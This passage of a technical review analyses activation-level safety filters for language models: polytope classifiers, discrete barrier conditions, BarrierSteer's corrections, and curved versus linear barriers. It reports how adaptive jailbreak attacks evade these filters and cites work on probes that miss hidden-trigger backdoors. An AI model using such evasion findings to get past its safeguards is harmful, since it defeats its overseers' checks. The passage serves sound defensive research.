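*Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (Uehara, Imai and colleagues, July 2026) suggests that far fewer facets may be enough. The researchers trained a separate polytope for each of the 14 BeaverTails categories. They replaced SaP's encoder with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct each hidden state by combining a few features from a large set, in this case 16,384.

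To choose the number of facets, they clustered the unsafe examples in each category and picked the number of clusters with the highest silhouette score, which is high when examples are close to their own cluster and far from the nearest other cluster. Each cluster supplied the starting direction for one facet, and training then adjusted the facets. On Qwen3.5-9B, this gave two facets for 12 of the 14 categories, and the classifiers for those 12 were right on about 95 to 99 percent of test examples. On Qwen2-1.5B, it gave two facets for 10 categories.

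Uehara and colleagues take this as suggestive evidence that each category has a simple linear boundary in the autoencoder's features. The design supports a weaker conclusion. A silhouette score requires at least two clusters, so the procedure could not have chosen one, and their separate search with random starting directions also began at two. The study therefore cannot show that a second facet improves on a single linear barrier.

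The comparison with random starts is also incomplete. Uehara and colleagues ran it only on the smaller model, where the best random start used between 5 and 25 facets. The autoencoder version was less accurate than the best random start in 9 of the 14 categories and more accurate in 4. The largest loss was for child abuse, where accuracy fell from 93.1 percent with five facets to 83.3 percent with two. Many of the extra facets in the random runs were redundant, however. For discrimination and violence, they mostly duplicated existing directions and barely changed accuracy.

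A complete filter has more than two planes. Uehara and colleagues trained one model for all the categories together, with 36 facets, close to the number at which SaP's accuracy levelled off. The model's accuracy was 94.0 percent. Replacing the flat facets with cones raised this to 95.6 percent, but the flat facets had unequal scales and the cones did not, which may explain part of the difference.

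Almost all of these results are for classifying new examples from the same dataset. The study did not test steering or resistance to jailbreaks. In the only test on other prompts, Uehara and colleagues used a polytope to filter 482 prompts to Qwen2-1.5B. The polytope raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 82.4 to 84.1 percent, but lowered the share of harmless prompts allowed from 96.5 to 89.3 percent.

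## Applying the barrier condition from one token to the next

Projection depends only on the current hidden state. It treats a score of 0.1 the same way whether the previous token scored 0.2 or 8, although a drop from 8 may be a warning that the next score will be negative. A barrier condition compares each score with the previous one and limits how far the score can fall in one step.

### Limiting the fall

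For a system that moves continuously, the condition is

ḃ ≥ −αb,

where ḃ is the rate at which b changes and α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. For the car that must stay two metres from a wall, b = d − 2. With α = 0.5 per second, the car may approach at up to 4 metres per second from ten metres away, at 1 metre per second from four metres away, and not at all from two metres away. Ames and colleagues contrast this with older methods that required ḃ ≥ 0 everywhere. Under that rule the car could never move toward the wall, however far away it was.

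If the score falls as fast as the condition allows, it follows the curve b(0)·e^(−αt), which approaches zero without reaching it. Outside the safe region b is negative, so −αb is positive and the score has to rise. For example, when the car is one metre from the wall, it must back away at 0.5 metres per second or faster. Ames and colleagues point out that this requirement is useful in practice because noise or an inaccurate model can push a system out of its safe region.

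Text generation moves in steps, one per token. Agrawal and Sreenath, in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, extended the idea to stepwise systems and applied it to the navigation of two-legged robots. A common form of the discrete condition, used for example in *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026), is

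b(next) ≥ (1 − α) · b(current), with 0 < α ≤ 1.

A short proof by induction shows that this keeps a safe start safe:

- At the start, b(h₀) ≥ 0 by assumption.
- Suppose b(hₜ) ≥ 0 at some step t. Since α is at most 1, the factor 1 − α is not negative, so (1 − α)·b(hₜ) ≥ 0. The condition then gives b(hₜ₊₁) ≥ 0.

The score is therefore non-negative at every step. Applying the condition t times also gives b(hₜ) ≥ (1 − α)ᵗ · b(h₀). With α = 0.5, a score that starts at 8 can fall no lower than 4 after one step, 2 after two and 1 after three.

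At α = 1, the condition becomes b(next) ≥ 0, which projection already enforces. The proof fails when α is greater than 1. With α = 1.5, for instance, a state that scores 2 could be followed by one that scores −1.

The α in the continuous condition is not quite the same as the α in the discrete one. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact conversion. If the continuous condition holds throughout an interval Δt, then b(next) ≥ e^(−αΔt) · b(current). With α = 0.5 and Δt = 1, the score may fall to 61 percent of its earlier value, compared with 50 percent under the discrete condition. The continuous α can be any positive number, but the discrete one can't exceed 1.

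For a fixed α below 1, the discrete condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary. At α = 0.5, a drop in the barrier value from 2 to 0.5 violates the condition, although both states are safe. A filter that enforces the condition would edit the second state, whereas projection would leave it unchanged.

### The correction for a linear barrier

Control engineers usually estimate the effect of a small step v from the gradient of b, the vector of its slopes. For a linear barrier the estimate is exact for a step of any size, because

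b(h + v) = w·(h + v) + c = b(h) + w·v.

A linear barrier has the same gradient, w, everywhere, so the gradient gives the exact change in score for a step of any size. A curved barrier's gradient changes along the step, so an estimate based on the gradient at the starting point can be wrong. For example, b(x) = 1 − x² accepts every x between −1 and 1. At x = 0.5, the score is 0.75 and the slope is −1, so the estimated score after a step of 0.6 is 0.15. The actual score at x = 1.1 is −0.21, so the barrier rejects that point.

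Agrawal and Sreenath found that enforcing a discrete barrier condition is generally a nonlinear optimisation problem, harder than the continuous version. A linear barrier on hidden states avoids this difficulty because the filter adds its correction directly to the state, and the score changes in proportion to the correction.

Call the state at the previous token h_prev and the state that the model has just computed h_prop, for "proposed". The filter looks for the shortest θ that satisfies

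b(h_prop) + w·θ ≥ (1 − α) · b(h_prev).

This is the projection problem with the margin m = (1 − α)·b(h_prev), so the same formula solves it:

θ = (max(0, (1 − α)·b(h_prev) − b(h_prop)) / ‖w‖²) w.

For a linear barrier, applying the barrier condition therefore means projecting with a margin that depends on the previous score. In the running example, w = (3, 4) and c = −10. Suppose the previous state was (4, 0), which scores 2, and the model then produces (1, 1), which scores −3. With α = 0.5, the discrete condition sets the margin at 1, so the filter moves the state 0.8 units, compared with 0.6 for plain projection.

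The condition can also require an edit when the proposed state is already safe. If the model had proposed (1, 2), which has a score of 1, a filter with α = 0.25 would require a score of at least 1.5, so it would move the state by 0.1 units.

If the previous state was unsafe, the margin is negative and the filter may accept another unsafe state. With α = 0.5 and a starting score of −4, the scores −2, −1, −0.5 and so on satisfy the condition without ever reaching the boundary. This matters when a harmful prompt puts the first state on the unsafe side. Projection would bring that state to the boundary immediately. Using the larger of 0 and (1 − α)·b(h_prev) as the margin keeps the barrier condition after a safe state and requires an immediate return to at least the boundary after an unsafe one.

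### What α means on each side of the boundary

Raising α makes the filter more permissive inside the safe region and stricter outside it. Inside, a higher α allows the score to fall faster. From a score of 2, the discrete condition requires the next score to be at least 1.98 when α = 0.01, but only 0 when α = 1. Outside, a higher α requires the score to return to the boundary faster. From a score of −2, the next score must be at least −1.98 when α = 0.01 and at least 0 when α = 1.

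This explains why two papers seem to disagree about which values of α are cautious. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control* treats small values as cautious because they keep the system farther from the boundary, while Tran and colleagues, who call α the steering strength, treat large values as cautious. Their filter intervenes only when the proposed state is unsafe, so α never limits how far the barrier value falls within the safe region, and a drop from 10 to 0.1 between two tokens passes without any edit.

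### BarrierSteer's update rule

BarrierSteer, the method of Tran and colleagues, treats the difference between successive hidden states as the motion that the model would make by default. With their default time step of 1 and a safety threshold of 0, the filter looks for the step u that solves

minimise ‖u − (hₜ − hₜ₋₁)‖²
subject to ∇b(hₜ)·u + α·b(hₜ) ≥ 0,

where ∇b is the gradient. It then replaces the proposed state hₜ with hₜ₋₁ + u. Tran and colleagues use neural networks as barriers in their main experiments, but the equation works just as well with a linear barrier, for which ∇b is simply w.

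The constraint uses the score at the proposed state hₜ, whereas the step starts from the previous state hₜ₋₁. In the standard condition both would refer to the same state. For a linear barrier, the score after an active correction is

b(hₜ₋₁) − α·b(hₜ).

With a previous score of 2 and a proposed score of −3, this comes to 2 + 0.03 = 2.03 for α = 0.01 and 2 + 3 = 5 for α = 1. The table compares these results with those of the other rules and includes a case where the previous state was also unsafe. Each cell gives the score after the smallest correction the rule allows.

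| Rule | Previous 2, proposed −3 | Previous −5, proposed −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Projection, m = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Discrete condition, α = 0.5 | 1 | −2.5 |
| BarrierSteer, α = 0.01 | 2.03 | −3 |
| BarrierSteer, α = 1 | 5 | −2 |

In the first case, BarrierSteer makes a larger correction than projection even when α is tiny. Since b(hₜ) is negative, the constraint requires the step to raise the score, so the filter cancels the whole fall from 2 to −3 and then adds an extra increase. α controls only the size of that increase. In the running example, the state moves about 1.0 unit with α = 0.01 and 1.6 units with α = 1, compared with 0.6 for projection.

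In the second case, BarrierSteer makes a smaller correction than projection. With α = 0.01, the constraint requires the step to raise the score by only 0.03. The model's own step already raises it by 2, so the filter leaves the state at −3. With α = 1, the step has to raise the score by 3, and the state ends at −2, still on the unsafe side.

The experiments fit this reading of α, at least for Qwen2-1.5B. An α of just 0.001 cut the success rate of standard attacks on that model from 24 to 0.2 percent. Raising α to 1 helped against attacks that adapt to the defence, but also increased the refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts from 28 to 77 percent.

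With a linear barrier, the rule keeps every later state safe if the first state is safe. Suppose the previous state's score, b(hₜ₋₁), is 0 or more after any correction. If the proposed state is safe, the filter accepts it. Otherwise, the filter corrects it to a score of b(hₜ₋₁) plus a positive amount, which is also safe. This argument needs hₜ₋₁ to be the corrected state, which fits Tran and colleagues' statement that the corrected state replaces the original in the decoding loop.

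The same arithmetic makes the correction grow over a run of unsafe proposals, even when the proposals get no worse. Suppose the model proposes a state with a score of −3 at each of four tokens in a row, starting from a previous score of 2. With α = 1, the corrected scores are 5, 8, 11 and 14. In the running example, the correction grows from 1.6 units at the first token to 3.4 units at the fourth. Projection would move each of these states 0.6 units, to a score of 0. The scores stop rising once the model proposes a safe state, because the filter accepts that state and the next step starts from it. With α = 0.01, the score after four tokens is only 2.12. Repeated overcorrection might therefore help explain why high values of α did so much damage on harmless prompts, though BarrierSteer's curved barriers make the link uncertain.

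### The local theorem

Tran and colleagues also give a theorem that compares the score b(h) at a state h before a single update with the score b(h′) at the state h′ after it. If h is safe, then b(h′) ≥ e^(−α)·b(h). If h is unsafe, the violation −b(h) shrinks to at most e^(−α) times its previous size. The theorem assumes that the barrier is smooth and that the simple model of the motion is accurate over one step.

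The proof treats h as the point where the motion begins. In the rule, the constraint refers to the proposed state hₜ, but the motion begins at hₜ₋₁. In the second case in the table, with h = hₜ, a score of −3 and α = 1, the theorem implies a new score of at least −3/e, or about −1.1, but the rule gives −2. A linear barrier has no curvature, so the error must come from the mismatch in starting points.

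Evaluating the constraint at hₜ₋₁ instead would remove the mismatch. For a linear barrier, the constraint would become w·u ≥ −α·b(hₜ₋₁), which is exactly the discrete condition. However, the bound for a safe start would be (1 − α)·b(hₜ₋₁), slightly weaker than the theorem's e^(−α)·b(hₜ₋₁), because the filter applies one step per token and cannot adjust it continuously. From a score of 2 with α = 0.5, the guaranteed minimum would be 1 rather than 1.21.

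Tran and colleagues say explicitly that the theorem does not guarantee that one update will reach the safe region, and that the filter checks the state again at every token. The structure of a transformer makes this repeated check essential.

### Where a correction goes next

When a driver brakes, the car is slower and farther from the wall a moment later than it would otherwise have been, because its next state builds on the corrected one. BarrierSteer's equation is based on the same idea, but a transformer does not compute the next hidden state from the corrected one in the same way. The following argument is a deduction from how transformers work, not an experimental result.

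Suppose a filter edits only the output of layer 20 in a 32-layer model, as BarrierSteer does. To compute that layer's output at the next token, the model runs layers 1 to 20 from the token's embedding. At each layer, attention also uses the states at earlier positions, but only as they entered that layer. Layer 20 therefore uses layer 19's outputs at those positions. The filter made its edit after layer 20, so none of these inputs contain it.

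Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) state in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* that the state at a given layer of a standard transformer can draw on earlier positions only through lower layers, so "a submodule never looks at its own output". Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) report in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* that information can return from higher layers to lower ones only through the chosen token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token carries at most about 17 bits.

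The edit changes the input to layers 21 to 32 at the current position, so it may change which token the model picks. At later positions, those layers also attend to the edited state, which may affect later token choices. But the edit can change later states at layer 20 only by changing which tokens the model picks.

Suppose the filter raises a score from −3 to 0, the model picks the same token it would have picked without the filter, and the unfiltered model would have scored −3.5 at the next position. The proposed state there still scores −3.5, so the earlier correction has not made it any safer. If the developer switched the filter off there, the score would stay at −3.5.

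This also explains the climbing scores in the earlier example. After BarrierSteer raises a state's score to 5, a new proposal at −3 looks like a fall of 8. Most of this fall appears because the model computed the new state without the correction, and the filter counts the missing correction as movement toward danger. The filter then cancels the apparent fall and adds 3 more.

None of this invalidates the induction proof, because the filter can overwrite the state at every token and so enforce the discrete condition every time. But the states stay safe because the filter keeps acting, and the proof does not cover tokens where the filter does not act.

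A car needs a rate limit because it cannot stop instantly, but the case for one is weaker when a filter can add any vector to the hidden state. Wang, Cohen and colleagues' definition of a control barrier function requires every safe state to have a permitted action that satisfies the barrier condition. Such a filter always has one, as long as w is not zero. Projection at every token is then enough to keep all the edited states in the safe region. The barrier condition adds a buffer, which may help if the classifier is slightly wrong near the boundary, but a fixed positive margin also provides one and does not depend on the previous token.

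### Filters that must look ahead

A rate limit would be more useful if the filter had to act before it saw the next state. The choice of token is the action that shapes the next state at layer 20. Miyaoka and Inoue's filter works at this level, although it scores text rather than hidden states. To apply a hidden-state barrier this way, a developer would have to run the first 20 layers for each candidate token and discard the candidates whose scores fall too far. This takes much more computation than a single vector addition and may leave no fluent candidates.

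The developer could instead train a model to predict the next score, but prediction errors weaken the guarantee. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) derives a bound for barriers in learned spaces. If the predicted state is off by at most ε and the barrier's score changes by at most L per unit of distance, only the larger region b ≥ −Lε/α is forward invariant. For a linear barrier, L equals ‖w‖. In the running example, with ‖w‖ = 5, ε = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the system could reach a score of −1, 0.2 units beyond the boundary. A smaller α loosens this bound because it weakens the pull back toward the safe region. Filters that edit the current state after the model has computed it avoid prediction error at the edited layer because they measure the score directly.

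### Editing several layers

Some filters edit more than one layer. LiSeCo corrects the state after many layers, and activation capping in Qwen 3 32B covers layers 46 to 53. At every later token, attention in layer 47 takes input from the edited output of layer 46, so the edit can influence later states from layer 47 upward without changing any token. It can affect later states at layer 46 and below only by changing which tokens are chosen. For a given text, the lowest edited layer therefore computes the same next state, before the filter edits it, as it would without the filter.

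Past corrections affect the states at the higher edited layers, but don't necessarily make them safer. Attention weights and transforms the earlier states before adding the result to the current one, so an edit that raised the score at layer 46 may not raise it at layer 47 for the next token. The filter therefore has to measure the score again at each layer. A developer could measure the effect of past corrections by generating a reply with the filter on, feeding the same tokens through the model with the filter off, and comparing the two sets of proposed states. They should match at the lowest edited layer, apart from rounding errors. Any difference at the higher layers would show how much earlier edits influence later states through attention.

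The argument does not hold for models that feed their internal states back to lower layers. Fan and colleagues built a transformer in which every layer reads a memory that combines the earlier states from all layers. Tirosh and colleagues trained models of up to one billion parameters that receive, along with each new token, the probabilities from which the model picked it. In such a model, a correction at layer 20 can change layer 20's state at the next token even if the chosen token stays the same, though it could move that state in either direction.

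## Curved barriers compared with linear ones

Suppose one direction in the hidden states tracks the dose of a medicine that a reply recommends. Doses near 0 and near 4 are dangerous, and doses near 2 are fine. No linear barrier can accept 2 and reject both 0 and 4, because its score at 2 is the average of its scores at 0 and 4, and the average of two negative scores is negative.

Two linear barriers solve this problem, one requiring x ≥ 1 and the other x ≤ 3. But no number of linear barriers can handle the reverse case, in which 0 and 4 are safe and 2 is not. A curved barrier such as b(x) = (x − 2)² − 1 can, since it is negative between 1 and 3 and positive outside that range.

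The most direct evidence on whether harmful hidden states form such pockets comes from BarrierSteer (Tran et al., February 2026, revised in May). BarrierSteer builds its filter from neural networks and also tests a version with linear barriers.

### Training neural barriers

Each barrier in BarrierSteer is a small neural network that turns a hidden state into one score. It has four intermediate layers, which produce 2,048, 1,024, 512 and 256 numbers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, rescales the result and applies GELU, a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. Without the rescaling and the GELU, the network would be a linear barrier, because multiplying by several matrices in a row is the same as multiplying by one.

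Training uses a hinge loss, as an SVM does. Unlike an SVM's training problem, this one is not convex, so runs with different random starts can end with different boundaries.

For Qwen2-1.5B, whose hidden states have 1,536 entries, one of these networks has 5,910,017 parameters, while a linear barrier has 1,537. BarrierSteer uses four networks by default, for a total of 23.6 million parameters. This is close to the 25.7 million in SaP, the safety polytope of Chen and colleagues.

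### Joining several barriers

A state is safe only if every barrier accepts it, so the natural joint score is the smallest of the individual scores. However, the smallest score has a kink wherever a different barrier becomes the lowest, and the direction of the correction jumps there. BarrierSteer replaces it with a smooth formula called log-sum-exp:

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln Σ exp(−κbₖ(h)).

The sum runs over the K barriers, and the positive number κ sets how closely B follows the smallest score.

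*Time-Varying Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety in Unmapped and Dynamic Environments* (2024) gives a short proof of how far the two can differ. Let m be the smallest score. One term of the sum is exp(−κm) and no term is larger, so the sum lies between exp(−κm) and K·exp(−κm). Taking logarithms and dividing by −κ, which reverses the inequalities, gives

m − (ln K)/κ ≤ B(h) ≤ m.

B is never above the smallest score, so B(h) ≥ 0 guarantees that every barrier accepts the state. But B can be too strict, because it can fall below the smallest score by up to (ln K)/κ. The gap is largest where all the scores are equal, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) shows for a robot among obstacles. With two barriers that both score 0.05 and κ = 10, B is 0.05 − 0.069 = −0.019, so the filter rejects a state that both barriers accept. If one of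 the scores were 1 instead, B would be almost exactly 0.05.

BarrierSteer avoids such false alarms by checking each barrier separately and leaving the state unchanged if it satisfies all of them. It uses B only to calculate the correction when the state violates at least one barrier. The gap then makes the state look more unsafe than it is, so the correction is larger than necessary.

*Control Barrier Corridors* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, warns that joining barriers this way often produces a region that is no longer convex. This cannot happen with linear barriers because their joint score B is concave. The accepted region is therefore convex, like a slightly shrunken polytope with rounded corners. With neural barriers, the region can have almost any shape.

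### Results against jailbreaks

Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer on four models with nine HarmBench attack methods, using harmful behaviours that were not in the barriers' training data. They averaged the results for the learned methods over several runs, five for BarrierSteer. They also ran an adaptive attack, which searches for prompts that succeed while the filter is active. The table gives attack success rates in percent, and the last column gives the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the filtered model refused. BarrierSteer's α, which sets the strength of its correction, was 0.01 for Qwen2 and 0.1 for the other models.

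| Model | No filter | SaP | BarrierSteer | BarrierSteer, adaptive attack | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.50 | 8.00 | 0.00 | 53.00 | 32.00 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.19 | 23.91 | 0.83 | 19.60 | 20.96 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.06 | 6.88 | 1.28 | 1.60 | 43.36 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.89 | 5.35 | 0.66 | 24.80 | 29.44 |

With SaP on Ministral, attacks succeeded much more often here than the 3.25 percent that Chen and colleagues reported. Tran and colleagues used a stricter split and point out that some earlier tests included behaviours that also appeared in training, so part of SaP's original success may not carry over to new kinds of request. For Qwen2, the new figure looks better than the original 11.81 percent only because the original average included an adaptive attack that always worked. On Ministral and Llama-2, a reminder in the prompt to answer responsibly protected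 the model better than SaP did.

These results do not isolate the effect of curvature, because SaP's concept encoder already curves its boundaries and the two methods also correct states differently. Making SaP's penalty for violations 20 times stronger left attack success on Gemma at 8.0 to 8.5 percent, so a weak penalty probably did not limit SaP's performance.

The adaptive attack succeeded on Gemma in 53 percent of cases, although none of the nine standard methods ever did. Raising α did not help, as the adaptive attack's success rate stayed between 53 and 73 percent across seven settings from 0.001 to 1. The attack may find prompts whose hidden states all the barriers accept, in which case the filter never acts and the strength of its correction makes no difference.

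On Ministral, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 19.6 to 11.3 percent, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 21 to 68 percent. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 62.6 to 10.3 percent. Results also varied widely between runs at α = 0.2, with a standard deviation of 24 points for refusals, so a developer could not rely on one trained filter behaving like the average.

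Qwen2 scored 24.94 percent on GSM8K without a filter and 12.95 percent with BarrierSteer, even at the low setting of α. The drop could come from a difference in how the researchers ran the filtered and unfiltered models, such as the format of the prompts, rather than from the corrections. In the February results, SaP, constant steering and directional ablation all scored between 12.4 and 13.1 percent on the same test, although they edit hidden states in very different ways. Lowering α to 0.001 also raised BarrierSteer's score only to 13.03 percent.

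BarrierSteer corrected one token in 2.40 milliseconds on an Nvidia H200 chip, compared with 190.67 for SaP. Generating complete replies with Qwen2 took 35.3 seconds without a filter, 39.4 with BarrierSteer and 102.1 with SaP. BarrierSteer is faster because it replaces SaP's 100 gradient steps with a formula, not because its boundaries are curved. Most of the 2.40 milliseconds is spent running the networks and computing their gradients, which a linear barrier would make unnecessary.

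### The same filter with linear barriers

For a cleaner comparison, Tran and colleagues trained one barrier for each of 14 categories of harm in WildGuardMix, a collection of labelled prompts. They did this once with neural networks and once with linear barriers, using the same data, the same model (Qwen2-1.5B) and the same 1,120 test prompts. They combined the 14 barriers in three ways:

- Top-2 uses only the two most violated barriers.
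- Quadratic programming (QP) finds the smallest change to the model's own step that satisfies every constraint.
- Log-sum-exp uses the joint score B, with κ = 0.01.

The table gives the percentage of harmful replies. Without a filter it was 22.77.

| Combination | Linear barriers | Neural barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Top-2 | 12.44 | 10.60 |
| QP | 8.87 | 1.82 |
| Log-sum-exp | 2.89 | 0.86 |

The neural barriers did better in every row. With log-sum-exp, about 10 of the 1,120 replies were harmful with neural barriers and 32 with linear ones, compared with 255 without a filter. This comparison is the strongest evidence that curved boundaries improve a working filter, because only the type of barrier changes. Still, the linear barriers removed 87 percent of the harmful replies, compared with 96 percent for the neural ones. Under QP, the neural barriers had a larger advantage, with about a fifth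 as many harmful replies as the linear ones.

The log-sum-exp row should be read with care because κ is so small. With 14 barriers and κ = 0.01, B can fall below the smallest score by up to (ln 14)/0.01, or about 264. In the polytope example, where b₁ = 3x + 4y − 10 and b₂ = x − 1.4, the state (1, 1) scores −3 and −0.4, but its joint score with κ = 0.01 is −71. With α = 1, as in this experiment, BarrierSteer would have to raise the score by 71 in one step, which means moving at least 25 units from the previous state. The nearest point that satisfies both constraints is only 0.6 units from (1, 1).

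The scores of the trained barriers may be on a different scale, so the example does not give the size of the real corrections. But the results for other values of κ are consistent with oversized corrections having prevented some harmful replies. With neural barriers, harmful replies rose from 0.86 percent at κ = 0.01 to 4.26 percent at κ = 1 and 9.02 percent at κ = 5. Tran and colleagues give a different explanation, that a small κ spreads the correction over all 14 categories, whereas a large κ concentrates it on the most violated one. Changing κ alters both the spread and the strictness, so these results cannot separate the two explanations. Adding (ln K)/κ back to B would test them by removing the extra strictness while keeping the spread.

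Large corrections can also damage the text. On Gemma, with four barriers and α = 0.2, lowering κ from 100 to 1 cut the score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, from 71 to 44 percent. In the 14-category experiment, Tran and colleagues report only the share of harmful replies. That measure counts incoherent replies and needless refusals as harmless, and Qwen2 refused most of XSTest's harmless prompts at α = 1. Part of the neural barriers' lead may therefore come from stopping more replies of every kind. Measuring refusals and fluency for both versions would show whether it does.

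A single neural barrier, trained on one category, left an average of 4.74 percent harmful replies across all 14 categories, while Top-2 left 10.60 percent even though it could choose from all the barriers. Tran and colleagues suggest that Top-2 fails because it ignores the other constraints, but a single barrier ignores even more of them. Since the networks were independent, their scores may not be comparable, and the barrier with the lowest score may not correspond to the most serious problem.

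Other work offers only indirect evidence on curvature. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) concludes that Llama-3.1-8B encodes information about harm in linearly separable form, after its probes reached F1 scores of 83 to 99 percent on three benchmarks. But the probes had 12.6 million parameters, while a linear barrier on one of that model's hidden states has 4,097, so their accuracy does not show that a flat boundary would be enough. The design of *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) is more informative because it varies the shape of the boundary and the number of probes independently.

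*Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness Against Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Attacks* uses a neural barrier to track whole conversations and filter out harmful queries as the context drifts. It reports better protection than safety training and prompt-based steering. This supports using neural barriers to detect harmful queries, but repairing a hidden state is a different task. No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison between linear and neural barriers or run BarrierSteer on a model larger than Gemma-2-9B. Tran and colleagues say the method is not ready for production.

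### What a flat boundary offers in return

A linear barrier allows an exact correction in one step, whereas a correction based on the slope of a curved barrier can miss the boundary by a wide margin. The curved barrier b(x) = (x − 2)² − 1 from the start of this section rejects everything between 1 and 3. At x = 2.1, the score is −0.99 and the slope is 0.2, so a slope-based correction moves 4.95 units, although the boundary at 3 is only 0.9 units away. At x = 2, the middle of the unsafe region, the slope is zero and gives no direction.

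A linear barrier's constant slope also makes the filter easier to inspect. Every correction points along w, so a developer can add w to a range of hidden states in advance and see how the replies change. A neural barrier corrects in a different direction at each state, so the developer can test only a sample of directions. Some untested directions may raise the score without making the reply safer, as may have happened with the neural network Chen and colleagues tried.

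A fixed direction may also be too crude a correction. Tran and colleagues used their neural barriers on Gemma to decide when to act, but added the same vector each time. Attacks still succeeded 18.17 percent of the time, compared with 19.50 percent without a filter and zero with BarrierSteer's own corrections, so good detection was not enough to prevent them. However, the vector was the difference between the average safe and unsafe states, added at a fixed strength, so the test does not show how well a trained linear barrier with exact corrections would have done.

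A linear barrier is also less able to memorise its training data, because it has only one weight per entry of the hidden state. The neural barriers have millions of parameters, and their HarmBench training data cover only 320 harmful behaviours. The neural barriers have done better in held-out tests so far, but the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts. Probes often lose accuracy on prompts from new collections, and nobody has compared the two kinds of barrier on such prompts.

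More flexible boundaries do not solve every detection problem either. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) considers a model that misbehaves only when a hidden trigger is present. If the trigger behaves like a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to any efficient test without the key, a neural probe can memorise its training examples and still do no better than guessing on new ones. For simpler triggers, according to the paper, a neural probe may succeed where a linear one fails. Ordinary harmful requests are probably closer to the simpler case, since probes trained on some of them detect others.

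Curved and linear barriers both depend on the classifier. In February, Tran and colleagues stated that BarrierSteer would keep a safe first state safe at every later step, and called this a safety guarantee for the language model. An early conference abstract for *BarrierSteer* likewise attached no condition to its guarantees. The revised theorem covers one update at a time, and the later abstract makes the guarantees "conditional on the learned barriers capturing the intended safety property", a condition that also applies to linear barriers.

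## Safety proofs for idealised transformers

The filters described so far overwrite the hidden state that they check. Silvestre et al. and Singh et al. instead steer a different one, the vector at the first position in the text. They prove that, in a simplified transformer, this keeps the vector at the last position, from which the model picks the next token, below a toxicity limit at every depth.

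### Depth as continuous time

The proofs replace the stack of layers with smooth motion of the hidden state. Each layer adds an update to the hidden state. Euler's method, a standard way to approximate the path of a moving point, similarly adds the current velocity times a small time step at each step. For example, a point that starts at 1 and whose velocity is always minus its position reaches 0.368 after one unit of time. Euler's method gives 0.316 with four steps and 0.362 with 32.

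Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, explain when a network with skip connections approximates such a motion. If the weights follow a fixed, bounded function of depth and the network's operations are smooth, adding layers while shrinking each update makes the error as small as desired. Learned weights must also not change too quickly from layer to layer. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) proves a similar convergence result for transformers whose tokens cannot attend to later ones, provided the weights approach a fixed function of depth as layers are added.

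A trained model has a fixed number of layers, so these limits do not show how well smooth motion describes it. On a smooth path, neighbouring updates point in nearly the same direction. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) found only weak correlations between neighbouring updates in real language models. Drawing also on experiments with small networks, they conclude that most layers act more like a group of similar estimators whose errors average out. Continuous depth is therefore a rough approximation at best.

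### Steering the first token

In Silvestre and colleagues' model, normalisation keeps every vector on an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in the space of hidden states. The filter sets the velocity u of the first vector, h₁, while attention and the feedforward parts move the others. The researchers compare this to putting a protective prefix before the prompt, except that the filter keeps adjusting the prefix through the layers. Every later position can attend to the first, so h₁ can influence all the other vectors.

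The barrier is b = γ − s(h_last), where s is a toxicity score and γ is the highest score allowed. The barrier condition uses the rate ḃ, which depends on the velocity of h_last. Through attention, that velocity depends on where h₁ is, but not on how fast h₁ is moving, so u has no immediate effect on ḃ. Instead, u appears only in the second derivative of b, because moving h₁ gradually changes how attention affects h_last.

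Engineers call the number of times they must differentiate a barrier before the control appears its relative degree, as *Exact-Time Safety Recovery using Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions with Optimal Barrier Tracking* (2026) defines it. Here the relative degree is two. A real car has the same property, since its pedals set its acceleration and only indirectly its speed. The usual remedy is to define a second barrier,

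b₁ = ḃ + αb,

and require ḃ₁ ≥ −α₁b₁. If b₁ starts at zero or above, it stays there. But b₁ ≥ 0 is just the ordinary barrier condition, so b stays at zero or above too.

A safe start now depends on velocity as well as position. For example, suppose a car is ten metres from a wall and must stay at least two metres away, with α = 0.5 and α₁ = 1. If it approaches at 3 metres per second, b = 8 and b₁ = −3 + 4 = 1, and the car must brake by at least 0.5 metres per second squared to satisfy the condition. At 5 metres per second, b₁ = −1, so the guarantee does not apply even though the car is still eight metres from the two-metre limit.

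### The surjectivity condition

The filter has control only if moving h₁ changes the velocity of h_last. Let M be the matrix that converts a small move of h₁ into a change in that velocity, before normalisation. Each attention head contributes to M in proportion to its attention weight from the last position to the first. Silvestre and colleagues require surjectivity, which means that moves of h₁ along the ellipsoid can change the velocity of h_last in every direction along the ellipsoid. For a single barrier, one direction that raises b is enough.

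They argue that, for any fixed set of hidden states, almost every choice of attention weights meets the condition. The determinant of M is an analytic function of the weights, which means a power series describes it near every point. It is not always zero, because M is a multiple of the identity matrix when every head attends equally to all positions and passes the vectors on unchanged. An analytic function that is nonzero somewhere can be zero only on a set of zero volume, so weights drawn at random would almost never give a zero determinant.

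Singh and colleagues point out that the exceptional weights in this result may differ from one set of hidden states to the next, so a developer must check a particular trained model at all the states on which the filter may run.

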